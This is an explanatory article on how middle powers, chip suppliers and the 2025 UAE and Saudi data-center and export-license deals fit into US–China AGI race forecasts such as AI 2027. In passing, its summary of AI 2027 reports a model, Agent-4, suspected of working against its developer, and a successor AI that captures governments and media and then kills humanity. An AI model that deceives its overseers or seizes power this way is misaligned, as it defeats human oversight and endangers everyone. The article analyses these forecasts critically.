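# Middle powers and Gulf computing deals in US–China AGI race scenarios

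## AGI race scenarios and the countries outside the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several detailed forecasts place its arrival in the late 2020s and usually describe the years before it as a race between the United States and China. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, noted in April 2026 that such accounts allow other countries little agency. In these accounts, other countries may find a niche, but they still rely on what one superpower or the other supplies. A forecast of this kind is a two-player scenario, in which only American and Chinese choices affect the outcome.

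Countries outside the race also supply and build AI infrastructure. A Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the best AI chips, using Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory, and Gulf states have announced very large data centers. It is harder to say whether any of this will affect how the race ends.

### Scenarios and probabilities

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 50 percent chance of AGI by some year. Once enough such forecasts have come due, anyone can score the forecaster by checking whether events rated at 50 percent happened about half the time. A scenario forecast is a story about one possible future, with dates, actors and causes. It will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, because each added detail lowers the odds that the whole story comes true. If a story has ten turns, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the full story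 has about an 11 percent chance. But a scenario shows how one event leads to the next, so readers can identify the step that looks weak. A scenario can also leave out an actor who belongs in it, a fault that a bare probability can't have because it names no actors.

The best-known AGI race scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on April 3 of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its own AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and by March OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers. The story later splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Americans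 or Chinese make nearly every decision that moves the plot. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The title *AI 2027* misleads people about the date. In a November 2025 note, its authors explained that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A distribution with a long tail can peak in 2027 and still have more than half of its weight after that. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer that the story places in early 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis is worth working through even when it is unlikely.

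Third countries matter little in fast scenarios partly because those scenarios end so soon. Chip factories and large data centers take years to build, so a latecomer has almost no time to build anything in a scenario that ends in 2027, but a good deal of time in one that ends in 2032.

### The frontier and the intelligence explosion

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets a numerical threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, about five times the figure *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4. France and Canada have no frontier developer by that standard. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) treat both countries as boundary cases because the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models but fall below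 the threshold on estimated computation.

Two-player scenarios rely heavily on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In their scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027. The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which they estimate is about half of current AI progress, with the other half coming from more hardware.

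If AI makes algorithmic progress four times faster, a leading developer achieves two years of progress at the ordinary pace in six months. A rival that starts six months behind and lacks this help falls further behind every week, and a country with no frontier developer at the start has nothing to accelerate. If intelligence explosions work this way, the case for ignoring such countries is strong.

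But the same paper predicts that the speed-up will run into limits. If research at its ordinary pace would have exhausted the available improvements in five to ten years, research 100 times as fast would exhaust them in roughly 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. Followers could catch up after that, unless the leader had already used the interval to do something irreversible.

### Why compute is the yardstick

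Compute means the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house those chips. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips*, calls the chips the most important physical input to AI. Analysts add up different chip models by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

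Estimates of the world total are rough. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the count in January 2026 at more than 15 million, with a power draw above 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Another Epoch AI estimate is that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 but only about 16 million were running, assuming chips take a quarter of a year to go from sale to operation. These figures age quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Counting in H100 equivalents also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly for running AI agents.

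Analysts rank countries by compute partly because they can count it. Researchers emigrate and algorithms leak, but servers have a physical location and usually a customs record. Compute is also scarce, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as limiting the whole AI buildout. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

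Those two shares leave about 18 percent for everyone else, which is more than China has. That 18 percent is spread across dozens of countries that have no common policy and don't form a third bloc. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also shows that a chip's location, owner and user can differ. For example, an American company can own every rack in a foreign data center.

Compute can also mislead as a measure of AI capability, because skill substitutes for some of it. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and pruning of training data. Talent is also more widely spread than chips. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and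 China. That count includes people who moved to California years ago, so it is better evidence of where researchers come from than of who employs them now.

### The route of one chip

An H100 begins as a design at Nvidia in California. The United States dominates AI chip design. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and the other large designers, Google, Amazon and AMD, are also American.

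Nvidia designs its AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, and to print the finest layers it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Because the machines contain American components, Washington has a say in who may buy them (Späth, 2026, *The Great AI Game*).

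The finished processor would sit idle most of the time if data reached it too slowly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips placed right beside it. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* reports that an H100 has six of these stacks around its processor, though some versions ship with only five switched on. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the supply of this memory, and the American company Micron is a smaller supplier. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging, which gives Taiwan a second role in the supply chain.

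Memory and packaging may limit AI chip production more than the printing of circuits does, though they get less attention. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main packaging process, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. A designer short of logic capacity can outbid a phone maker for it, but memory and packaging have few other buyers left to outbid, so making more AI chips requires new plants.

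After packaging, manufacturers mount the chip in a server and the server in a rack. The rack most often ends up in the United States, which has more than ten times as many data centers as any other country. China is strongest at the other end of the chain, in raw materials, and refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, by Späth's figures. The full chain includes far more companies than this outline covers; ETO's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* counts 274 across North America, Europe and Asia.

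### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and writers on AI define the term in different ways. In a paper on national AI programs, Chatham House uses it for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in the AI race but still aim to influence how AI develops. Schwab and colleagues apply it to a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say in how companies deploy their models. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses it for advanced economies with some path to a niche or to leverage, and suggests "the G20 without the United States and China" as a shorthand.

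These definitions agree on Germany and Japan but differ on harder cases such as the United Arab Emirates, a small, rich country with few AI researchers of its own. The G20 shorthand excludes the Emirates but includes Argentina, which shows the shorthand's limits. Chatham House includes the Emirates, citing its cheap electricity and a commitment to put $200 billion into AI infrastructure. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), speed matters even more than cheap power. In its model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center over $500 million. Carnegie ranks the United States and the Emirates as the top places to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts announced projects in the Emirates at 5 gigawatts, about half of what all the world's AI chips drew at the start of 2026, though projects of this size are often delayed.

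Taiwan makes chips that the AI industry cannot do without, but only a handful of governments recognize it as a state. Chatham House's table of middle powers omits it, and it is not a member of the G20. Schwab and colleagues include it because it makes and enforces its own AI rules. A definition that excludes such an important chipmaker is poorly suited to studying an AI race. Späth writes that Taiwan keeps its most advanced chipmaking processes at home because the world's need for them helps to deter a Chinese attack. Taiwan would therefore find it hard to use that need as a threat without weakening its own protection.

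India appears on every list of middle powers. It has an enormous market and many engineers, and it ranks tenth on the index that Chatham House uses, but it has little compute so far. Its three announced gigawatt-scale projects, which total 5 gigawatts, would change that if India builds them.

The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models, has its head office in London but is American-owned. Schwab and colleagues consider where a frontier developer has its headquarters and class Britain as a middle power, which is consistent only if the American parent company counts as the developer. There is a fair argument for this reading, because DeepMind runs on Google's chips and Google decides how many it gets. One Epoch AI analyst guesses that DeepMind's share is slightly under half of Google's total. Britain lacks the hardware, though it has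 the laboratory and many of the scientists and can regulate both.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) defines middle powers as nations with institutional and industrial capacity but no ability to develop frontier AI, and adds that they do not control whether and how AI gets built. That may well be true, but defining middle powers by what they lack settles in advance whether they can alter the race. A more neutral definition is a country other than the United States or China with enough money, industry or computing capacity to affect AI development. The Emirates, Taiwan and Britain easily meet this definition, and India meets it mostly because of its industry and its plans.

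A country can affect AI development without changing how a race to AGI ends. If other countries could act, several conclusions of a two-player forecast might change: who leads and by how much, how long the leader could pause without losing its lead, and whether a deal between Washington and Beijing would be enough. Späth gives a reason to expect few changes, arguing that the superpowers are in a winner-takes-all contest, while everyone else needs only AI that is good enough and can get it without building frontier models. But *AI 2027* gives China about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and attributes the shortfall largely to export controls, which China partly evades with smuggled Taiwanese chips. That share already depends on what companies and officials do in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and the scenario holds their behavior fixed.

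## How the scenarios portray other countries

In *AI 2027*, Russia attempts a theft, European leaders hold summits, and the British government has an agreement with OpenBrain. Almost none of this affects how the story ends, for reasons that differ by country.

A forecast can leave a country out in four ways. The country may be absent, with no mention at all. It may be absorbed, meaning the forecaster counts its people or machines in the American total. It may be passive, meaning events affect it but it makes no decisions. Or it may be ineffective, meaning it makes a decision that doesn't change what happens.

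A critic has to correct these omissions in different ways. The critic can simply add a country that is missing, or list a country separately if it was counted only as part of a total. For a passive country, the critic has to name a decision it could have made. Ineffective countries are the hardest to argue about, because the author has already considered what they might do and judged that it would fail.

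### Before the October 2027 vote

Taiwan comes up more often than any other third country, but neither its government nor the chipmaker TSMC ever makes a decision, such as whom to supply first. In mid-2026 China is smuggling Taiwanese chips, and Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading the island. After Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027, both superpowers move military forces around Taiwan. In August TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips, and Chinese hawks again urge action.

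Russia also tries to steal Agent-2, but fails because it waited too long and had not put enough effort into infiltrating the right places. Its spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AGI project that could use them. By that reasoning, the same secrets would be more useful to a country with a serious AGI project.

In May 2027 America's allies are "out of the loop." OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, before deployment, but the company counts only external release as deployment. Its new model, Agent-3, runs solely inside the company, so OpenBrain tells Britain nothing about it. The European Union is also uninformed, because OpenBrain has not released its best models there. This is one of the more convincing details in the story, since a government whose access depends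 on a product launch will learn little about a company that keeps its best model for its own research. It is less convincing that Britain, which has capable intelligence services, does nothing about this for five months.

In August the White House shares some useful information with its Five Eyes intelligence allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and gives them limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3. It wants their goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict. American officials must therefore think allied help could be useful, but nobody in the story asks for it.

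In October, a whistleblower leaks the New York Times a memo with evidence that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The allies realize that Washington has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The summits have no effect. The White House tightens its control over OpenBrain for other reasons: the model may be misaligned, one company is becoming too powerful, and people are worried about ordinary problems such as job losses. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Those in favor argue that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty, both of which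 seem extreme and unlikely to them. Yet China has just joined a public demand for a pause. One month later, in the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty, and the American president turns him down.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the ending where AI kills almost everyone, and 6–4 to slow down in the ending where people survive. The difference is only two votes, so joint pressure from several allied governments might change the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why Russia's theft fails and why Britain remains uninformed, but not why the summits fail.

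Russian propaganda is the foreign action that most clearly affects the outcome. Russian and Chinese bots add to the American public's backlash against AI, and public pressure is one of the two reasons for the vote to slow down.

### The two endings

The race ending barely mentions other countries. The United States and China arm themselves with AI-designed weapons while the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror." The superpowers' AIs then arrange a peace and agree on a joint successor, which is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. By late 2029 robots and factories have filled the special economic zones in the two countries, and new zones open all over the world. Host governments must have allowed this, but the only explanation is an aside that the zones are easy to sell because early investors are now trillionaires. In mid-2030 the successor AI decides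 that people are in its way and kills them.

Land is arguably the last thing other countries have to bargain with, but no government in the story refuses or even delays. By then the AI is far better at politics than any human and has captured governments and media, so a refusal might not have lasted long.

The slowdown ending contains more diplomacy. In December 2027, officials consider merging American and Chinese research into one international project, or creating an AI inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Either body could have given other countries a seat, but the two superpowers don't trust each other enough to create either. In February 2028, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures." Some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, though Europe's capabilities are still insufficient. The Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily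 as they become less relevant. By then, AI speeds up American algorithmic research by a factor of 200 and Chinese research by a factor of 150, so a new European project has no chance of catching up, though this gap would not explain the failure of a project started in 2025.

Taiwan plays no part in the plot after December 2027, when China is still preparing to invade. A peace treaty in July 2028 requires both superpowers to replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and by August chip factories are converting to make them. If TSMC still supplies most American AI chips, much of this work has to happen in Taiwan, which is not a party to the treaty.

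Verification has a similar gap. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a system in which the United States and China register their advanced chips with each other. They accept that each side may hide a few data centers, because a cluster with 5 percent of the earlier compute could do research only about 5 percent as fast. But the registers would not cover compute in third countries, which is not secret and, by the story's own figures, not that small.

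The American AI tells its Chinese counterpart that it will one day fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies." In 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government, and similar events follow elsewhere. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. OpenBrain's committee had earlier discussed whether its AI should balance the interests of all humans or just Americans, but mostly avoided the question.

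| Country or group | Role in *AI 2027* | Date | Kind of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the Gulf states | None by name | None | Absent |
| Taiwan | Makes chips; China considers invading | 2026–2027 | Passive |
| Russia | Fails to steal Agent-2 | February 2027 | Ineffective |
| Britain and the EU | Hear nothing of Agent-3 | May 2027 | Passive |
| Five Eyes partners | Receive limited access | August 2027 | Passive |
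| European states, India, Israel, Russia | Demand a pause | October 2027 | Ineffective |
| Russia | Spreads anti-AI propaganda | October 2027 | None: may affect the vote |
| Rest of the world | Watches the arms race, then hosts robot zones | 2029, race ending | Passive |
| Russia and some European leaders | Threaten countermeasures; call for a separate AI effort | February 2028, slowdown ending | Ineffective |
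| Middle East, Africa, South America | Watch uneasily | February 2028, slowdown ending | Passive |
| American allies | Share in future space colonies | July 2028, slowdown ending | Absorbed |
| Taiwan (unnamed) | Its factories convert to treaty chips | August 2028, slowdown ending | Absorbed |
| Developing countries | Escape poverty through aid and basic income | 2029, slowdown ending | Passive |
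| Most countries | Join an American-controlled world government | 2030, slowdown ending | Ineffective |

Russia has no serious AGI project, but it makes more decisions in the story than any American ally. No decisions are made by the countries that supply the American side with chips, memory and machines.

Since April 2025, the web version of *AI 2027* has gained notes about the dates and a different technical method for the theft of Agent-2. The passages about other countries up to the October vote have not changed.

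### The missing fifth of the world's compute

In August 2027 China has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent. That leaves 20 percent with no named holder. Whoever these holders are, they have as much compute as OpenBrain and twice as much as China, though nothing suggests that they act together. (A passage about November mentions another 20 percent, which OpenBrain cannot easily use. That compute is American and belongs to the 70 percent.)

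The compute supplement to *AI 2027* (2025), by co-author Romeo Dean, counts the world's compute once by owner and once by user. Microsoft, for instance, is an owner that rents compute to OpenAI, a user. The two counts give different shares for the end of 2027.

| Share of world compute | Story, August 2027 | Owners, end of 2027 | Users, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 87% | about 76% |
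| China | 10% | 8% (four largest companies only) | about 13% |
| Everyone else | 20% (by subtraction) | 5% | 11% |

The American figure for users is the remainder after subtracting the other two, because the separate entries do not quite add up. For example, Elon Musk's xAI is supposed to use exactly the compute it owns, but it owns 9 percent and uses 12 percent.

The story counts compute by who uses it. It gives OpenBrain 20 percent of the world's compute, which matches the share that the leading company uses in the supplement; that company owns only about 6 percent. The users' column is therefore the right comparison, and it accounts for 11 of the 20 missing points. The difference in dates explains about one more. Users in the rest of the world have 18 percent at the end of 2024 and 11 percent at the end of 2027, and a straight line between those figures gives roughly 12 percent for August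 2027.

About eight points remain unexplained. The supplement assigns them to the United States and China, whose shares are both higher there than in the story. Rounding may explain some of this, since the story gives these shares only in multiples of ten. If the story's shares are by owner, about 15 points would be unexplained.

The gap also remains when compute is counted by location. Dean expects AI to draw about 60 gigawatts worldwide by December 2027, with 50 in the United States. That leaves 17 percent for all other countries, including China. If China has 10 percent, only about 7 percent is left for everyone else, though power is an imperfect measure of compute because older chips need more of it for the same work. The story's split is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for compute added since 2022, which leaves 18 percent outside the United States and China, than to the forecast in its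 own supplement.

The counts by owner and by user also show how a forecast can include other countries' compute in the American or Chinese total. At the end of 2024, owners in the rest of the world hold 9 percent of compute. Dean assigns about half of that to Chinese users, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies probably use the chips or smuggle them home. He infers this from where the data centers are, without a count of the chips involved. That leaves roughly 4.5 points for everyone else, but users in the rest of the world have 18, so the other 13.5 points, three-quarters of what they use, must come from American owners. If a French bank rents servers from Microsoft, for example, that compute is American in the count by owner and part of the rest of the world in the count by user. Some of the compute in Malaysia and Singapore belongs to the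 rest of the world by owner but is counted as Chinese by user.

Dean attributes the falling shares to larger companies crowding out everyone else. Smaller American firms also lose ground because they have weaker economic incentives to expand. The decline is only relative, since compute owned in the rest of the world still grows from about 0.8 million H100-equivalents to 5 million, while the world total rises from 8.5 million to 100 million. The forecast is about companies, and in it no government outside China buys chips for strategic reasons. It was published before the Gulf agreements. It also groups the rest of the world into one category, whereas the Europe 2031 scenario gives shares by region.

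Foreign suppliers matter more to this forecast than foreign owners do. In the supplement, the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year because chips become 1.35 times as efficient and chip output grows 1.65-fold. Packaging and memory again limit output. TSMC had announced that its packaging capacity would grow 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at the same rate. Dean assumes that both companies will double their production each year, then divides that growth rate by 1.2 because manufacturing is getting harder.

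If both companies had kept to 1.6, chip output with the same correction would grow only 1.33-fold a year, and the world would end 2027 with perhaps 50 to 65 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million. Investment decisions in Taiwan and South Korea therefore account for a third to a half of the scenario's compute, although the supplement treats them as a trend. A shortfall would affect every buyer, so it would be more likely to delay the race than to change who is ahead.

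### Two earlier strategies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave other countries a larger part in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He too expected AGI around 2027 and a contest with China. He also worried about American companies building their largest data centers in Gulf monarchies, which could offer money and energy. A host government might steal the models or seize the machines, so he wanted the data centers in the United States or in close democratic allies. In his account, a decision by the Gulf states could change the outcome, but he considers it only as a danger.

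He also proposed an alliance of democracies to build superintelligence. Britain would bring DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their parts of the chip supply chain, and other allies a broader industrial base. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against others without each other's consent. A wider group of countries would receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. The alliance would absorb its members into the American side, but on terms they could negotiate. The precedent is not very reassuring for them, because Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946.

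In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a race for dominance would provoke sabotage. In their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then to missile strikes on data centers. Because each side knows this, neither dares to try.

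The paper calls its plan the "Multipolar Strategy," but its main example, a hypothetical US Manhattan Project for superintelligence, describes only the Chinese government's reaction. Taiwan takes no action in the paper, which treats it as a risk to the chip supply that the United States should reduce by making chips at home. Singapore is the setting for a hypothetical smuggling case, in which a facility buys chips under a valid license and reroutes them to China. Other countries could share in a joint laboratory, a "CERN for AI," but Hendrycks and colleagues mention it only briefly and note that it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project.

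One part of the theory gives third countries more power than these examples do, because a project is at risk if any rival considers it unacceptable, even one that is not a superpower. Some of the methods also require few resources. The paper argues that a state needs only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, to spy on most AI companies. Many governments could obtain one. The threat of sabotage would also give them leverage to demand inspections, which Britain lacks in *AI 2027*. This case fits none of the four kinds of omission. A middle power's decision to use these methods could change the outcome, but the paper does not consider which middle powers might do so.

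There are good reasons to doubt that many middle powers would attempt sabotage. Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know what the others will tolerate and how they will respond, and every additional saboteur makes a misreading more likely. A middle power that damaged an American data center would also have to withstand retaliation. An American ally would be in an even worse position, because it would be attacking the country it relies on for defense.

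## The UAE and Saudi data-center agreements of 2025

*AI 2027* names no Gulf state. Six weeks after its publication, President Trump and UAE President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of plans for the largest AI campus outside the United States. During Trump's Gulf tour, American chip companies also announced large sales to Saudi Arabia. The plans are big enough to matter to a forecast, but only some are binding, and by December 2026 only a small part of the capacity was complete.

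### What each side gave

The Abu Dhabi campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The two governments reserved the compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the Emirates, so the hyperscalers could serve a large market from there.

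The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that would need nearly a tenth of the power that all the world's AI chips drew in January 2026. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after the unveiling, OpenAI named the partners as itself, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. It presented the project as part of a program that helps governments build "sovereign AI capability." Sovereign AI usually means AI that a state can keep using on its own terms if a foreign supplier or government withdraws. Stargate UAE doesn't obviously meet that definition, because it depends on American chips, partners and export licenses.

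In return, the Emirates offered investment. They had already pledged $1.4 trillion to the United States, and the Stargate agreement added investment in Stargate's American data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, described the commitment in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) as "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, so the Emirates have to pay for building in the United States as well as at home.

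The Emirati government also promised to prevent diversion, the rerouting of chips to buyers that Washington has not approved, and to help vet the campus's customers. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China as well, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This is the term most relevant to a race scenario because it takes a rich customer and possible partner away from China. Two-player scenarios treat such alignments as settled from the start, but the United States had to offer chips in exchange for this one.

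Saudi Arabia's deals mainly involved the company Humain rather than a single central campus. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025 to carry out the national AI plan. That month, Nvidia agreed to ship Humain 18,000 of its GB300 chips, according to the newsletter article *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals*. Saudi Arabia and the UAE together were to receive hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, including types that earlier administrations had restricted. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House in November 2025, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center that his company xAI would develop with Humain, and Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

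These arrangements differ a good deal in how firmly they commit anyone:

| Arrangement | Date | Form | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE AI framework | May 2025 | Signed by the two governments | 5 GW campus; matching investment in the United States |
| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | Partnership of six companies | 1 GW |
| Nvidia chips for Humain | May 2025 | Announced sale | 18,000 GB300s |
| Humain–xAI data center | November 2025 | Announced plan | 500 MW |
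| Humain's further Nvidia purchases | November 2025 | Statement of intent | 600,000 chips |

The last row lists the most chips and the weakest commitment. To buy 600,000 chips, Humain would need export licenses, tens of billions of dollars and a great deal of electricity, and it had secured none of these for an order of that size.

### The licenses, step by step

An export license is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer or country. Nvidia could not send its best chips to G42 or Humain without one, so the May agreements had little practical effect until the Commerce Department acted.

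Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. G42 would receive a fifth of them and American companies the rest. The figure came from unnamed people who knew of a draft, and it described a ceiling on future licenses, not a delivery schedule. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 builders were already at work on Stargate UAE while the American rules for exporting the chips were still undefined.

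American companies received chips in the Emirates before G42 had its own approval. Microsoft said in early November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and had obtained licenses in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

The Commerce Department approved chip sales to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain on November 19, 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department wrote that "both companies" could purchase "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, which leaves it unclear whether they share that number. Two Bloomberg reporters wrote "each" on the day of the statement, Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* and Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. On that reading, the combined ceiling was 70,000. The word "equivalent" lets the companies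 buy a different mix of chips with the same total computing power.

Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper that carried Reuters's story, valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. G42's approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the reported draft would have given it, and Humain's covered about 6 percent of the 600,000 it said it wanted.

The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to both approvals and said it would monitor compliance. The people who described the approvals to Hawkins would not specify the security conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether the department requires, for example, on-site inspectors or only paperwork. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute in Washington, supports the exports but urges the government to publish the requirements.

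The largest change came on July 10, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of NATO members and other close partners. Freifeld of Reuters noted that the UAE is the only country on the list that doesn't belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, in which governments coordinate what they will sell to whom. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is on the list.

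Membership would normally have freed most buyers in the country from the chip license. The Bureau made an exception. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it kept the license requirement for AI chips going to the Emirates and then exempted specific buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
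- two Emirati AI companies
- certain American companies and their Emirati subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Apple and xAI

The law firm Steptoe, in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, identified the two Emirati companies as G42 and Core42, a member of the G42 group. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, still needs licenses, but the Bureau intends to review its applications favorably. A shipment is license-free only if the buyer and every end user are on the approved list, and the general rules on prohibited uses and users still apply to all of them.

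The change removed G42's November 2025 ceiling, because the ceiling was a licensed quantity and G42 no longer needs a license. G42 and Core42 will lose the approval on April 6, 2027, unless they have "become U.S. companies" by then or the Bureau approves them again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means. It could mean a new legal seat or American owners.

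G42 seems to be considering the second. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that its executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that G42 and Humain keep their access to American technology through outside capital and a possible American majority. If he is right, what companies must offer for chips has grown within two years from investment pledges to control of the company. A sale would also change the compute statistics, because any count by owner would list G42's servers as American even though they were still in Abu Dhabi.

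Humain has no such exemption and still needs licenses. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if Washington offers other Gulf states similar terms.

### What stood on the ground in late 2026

The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were nearly ready, but nobody had reported them running. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that G42's data-center company, Khazna, announced on December 8, 2026, that it had finished the two buildings that will hold them. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and controls before customers use the computers. Khazna could still have met its fourth-quarter target.

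Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. Khazna was also preparing to start the next phase and to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates. The buildings were finished nineteen months after the announcement, which is fast for a project of this size, especially during a war.

The number of chips that 200 megawatts can power depends on the chip model. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia uses 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the two Abu Dhabi buildings would hold about 64,000 chips, nearly twice as many as G42's November 2025 authorization allowed. American tenants can bring chips under their own approvals, but the July rule still came at a useful time for G42, about five months before the buildings were finished.

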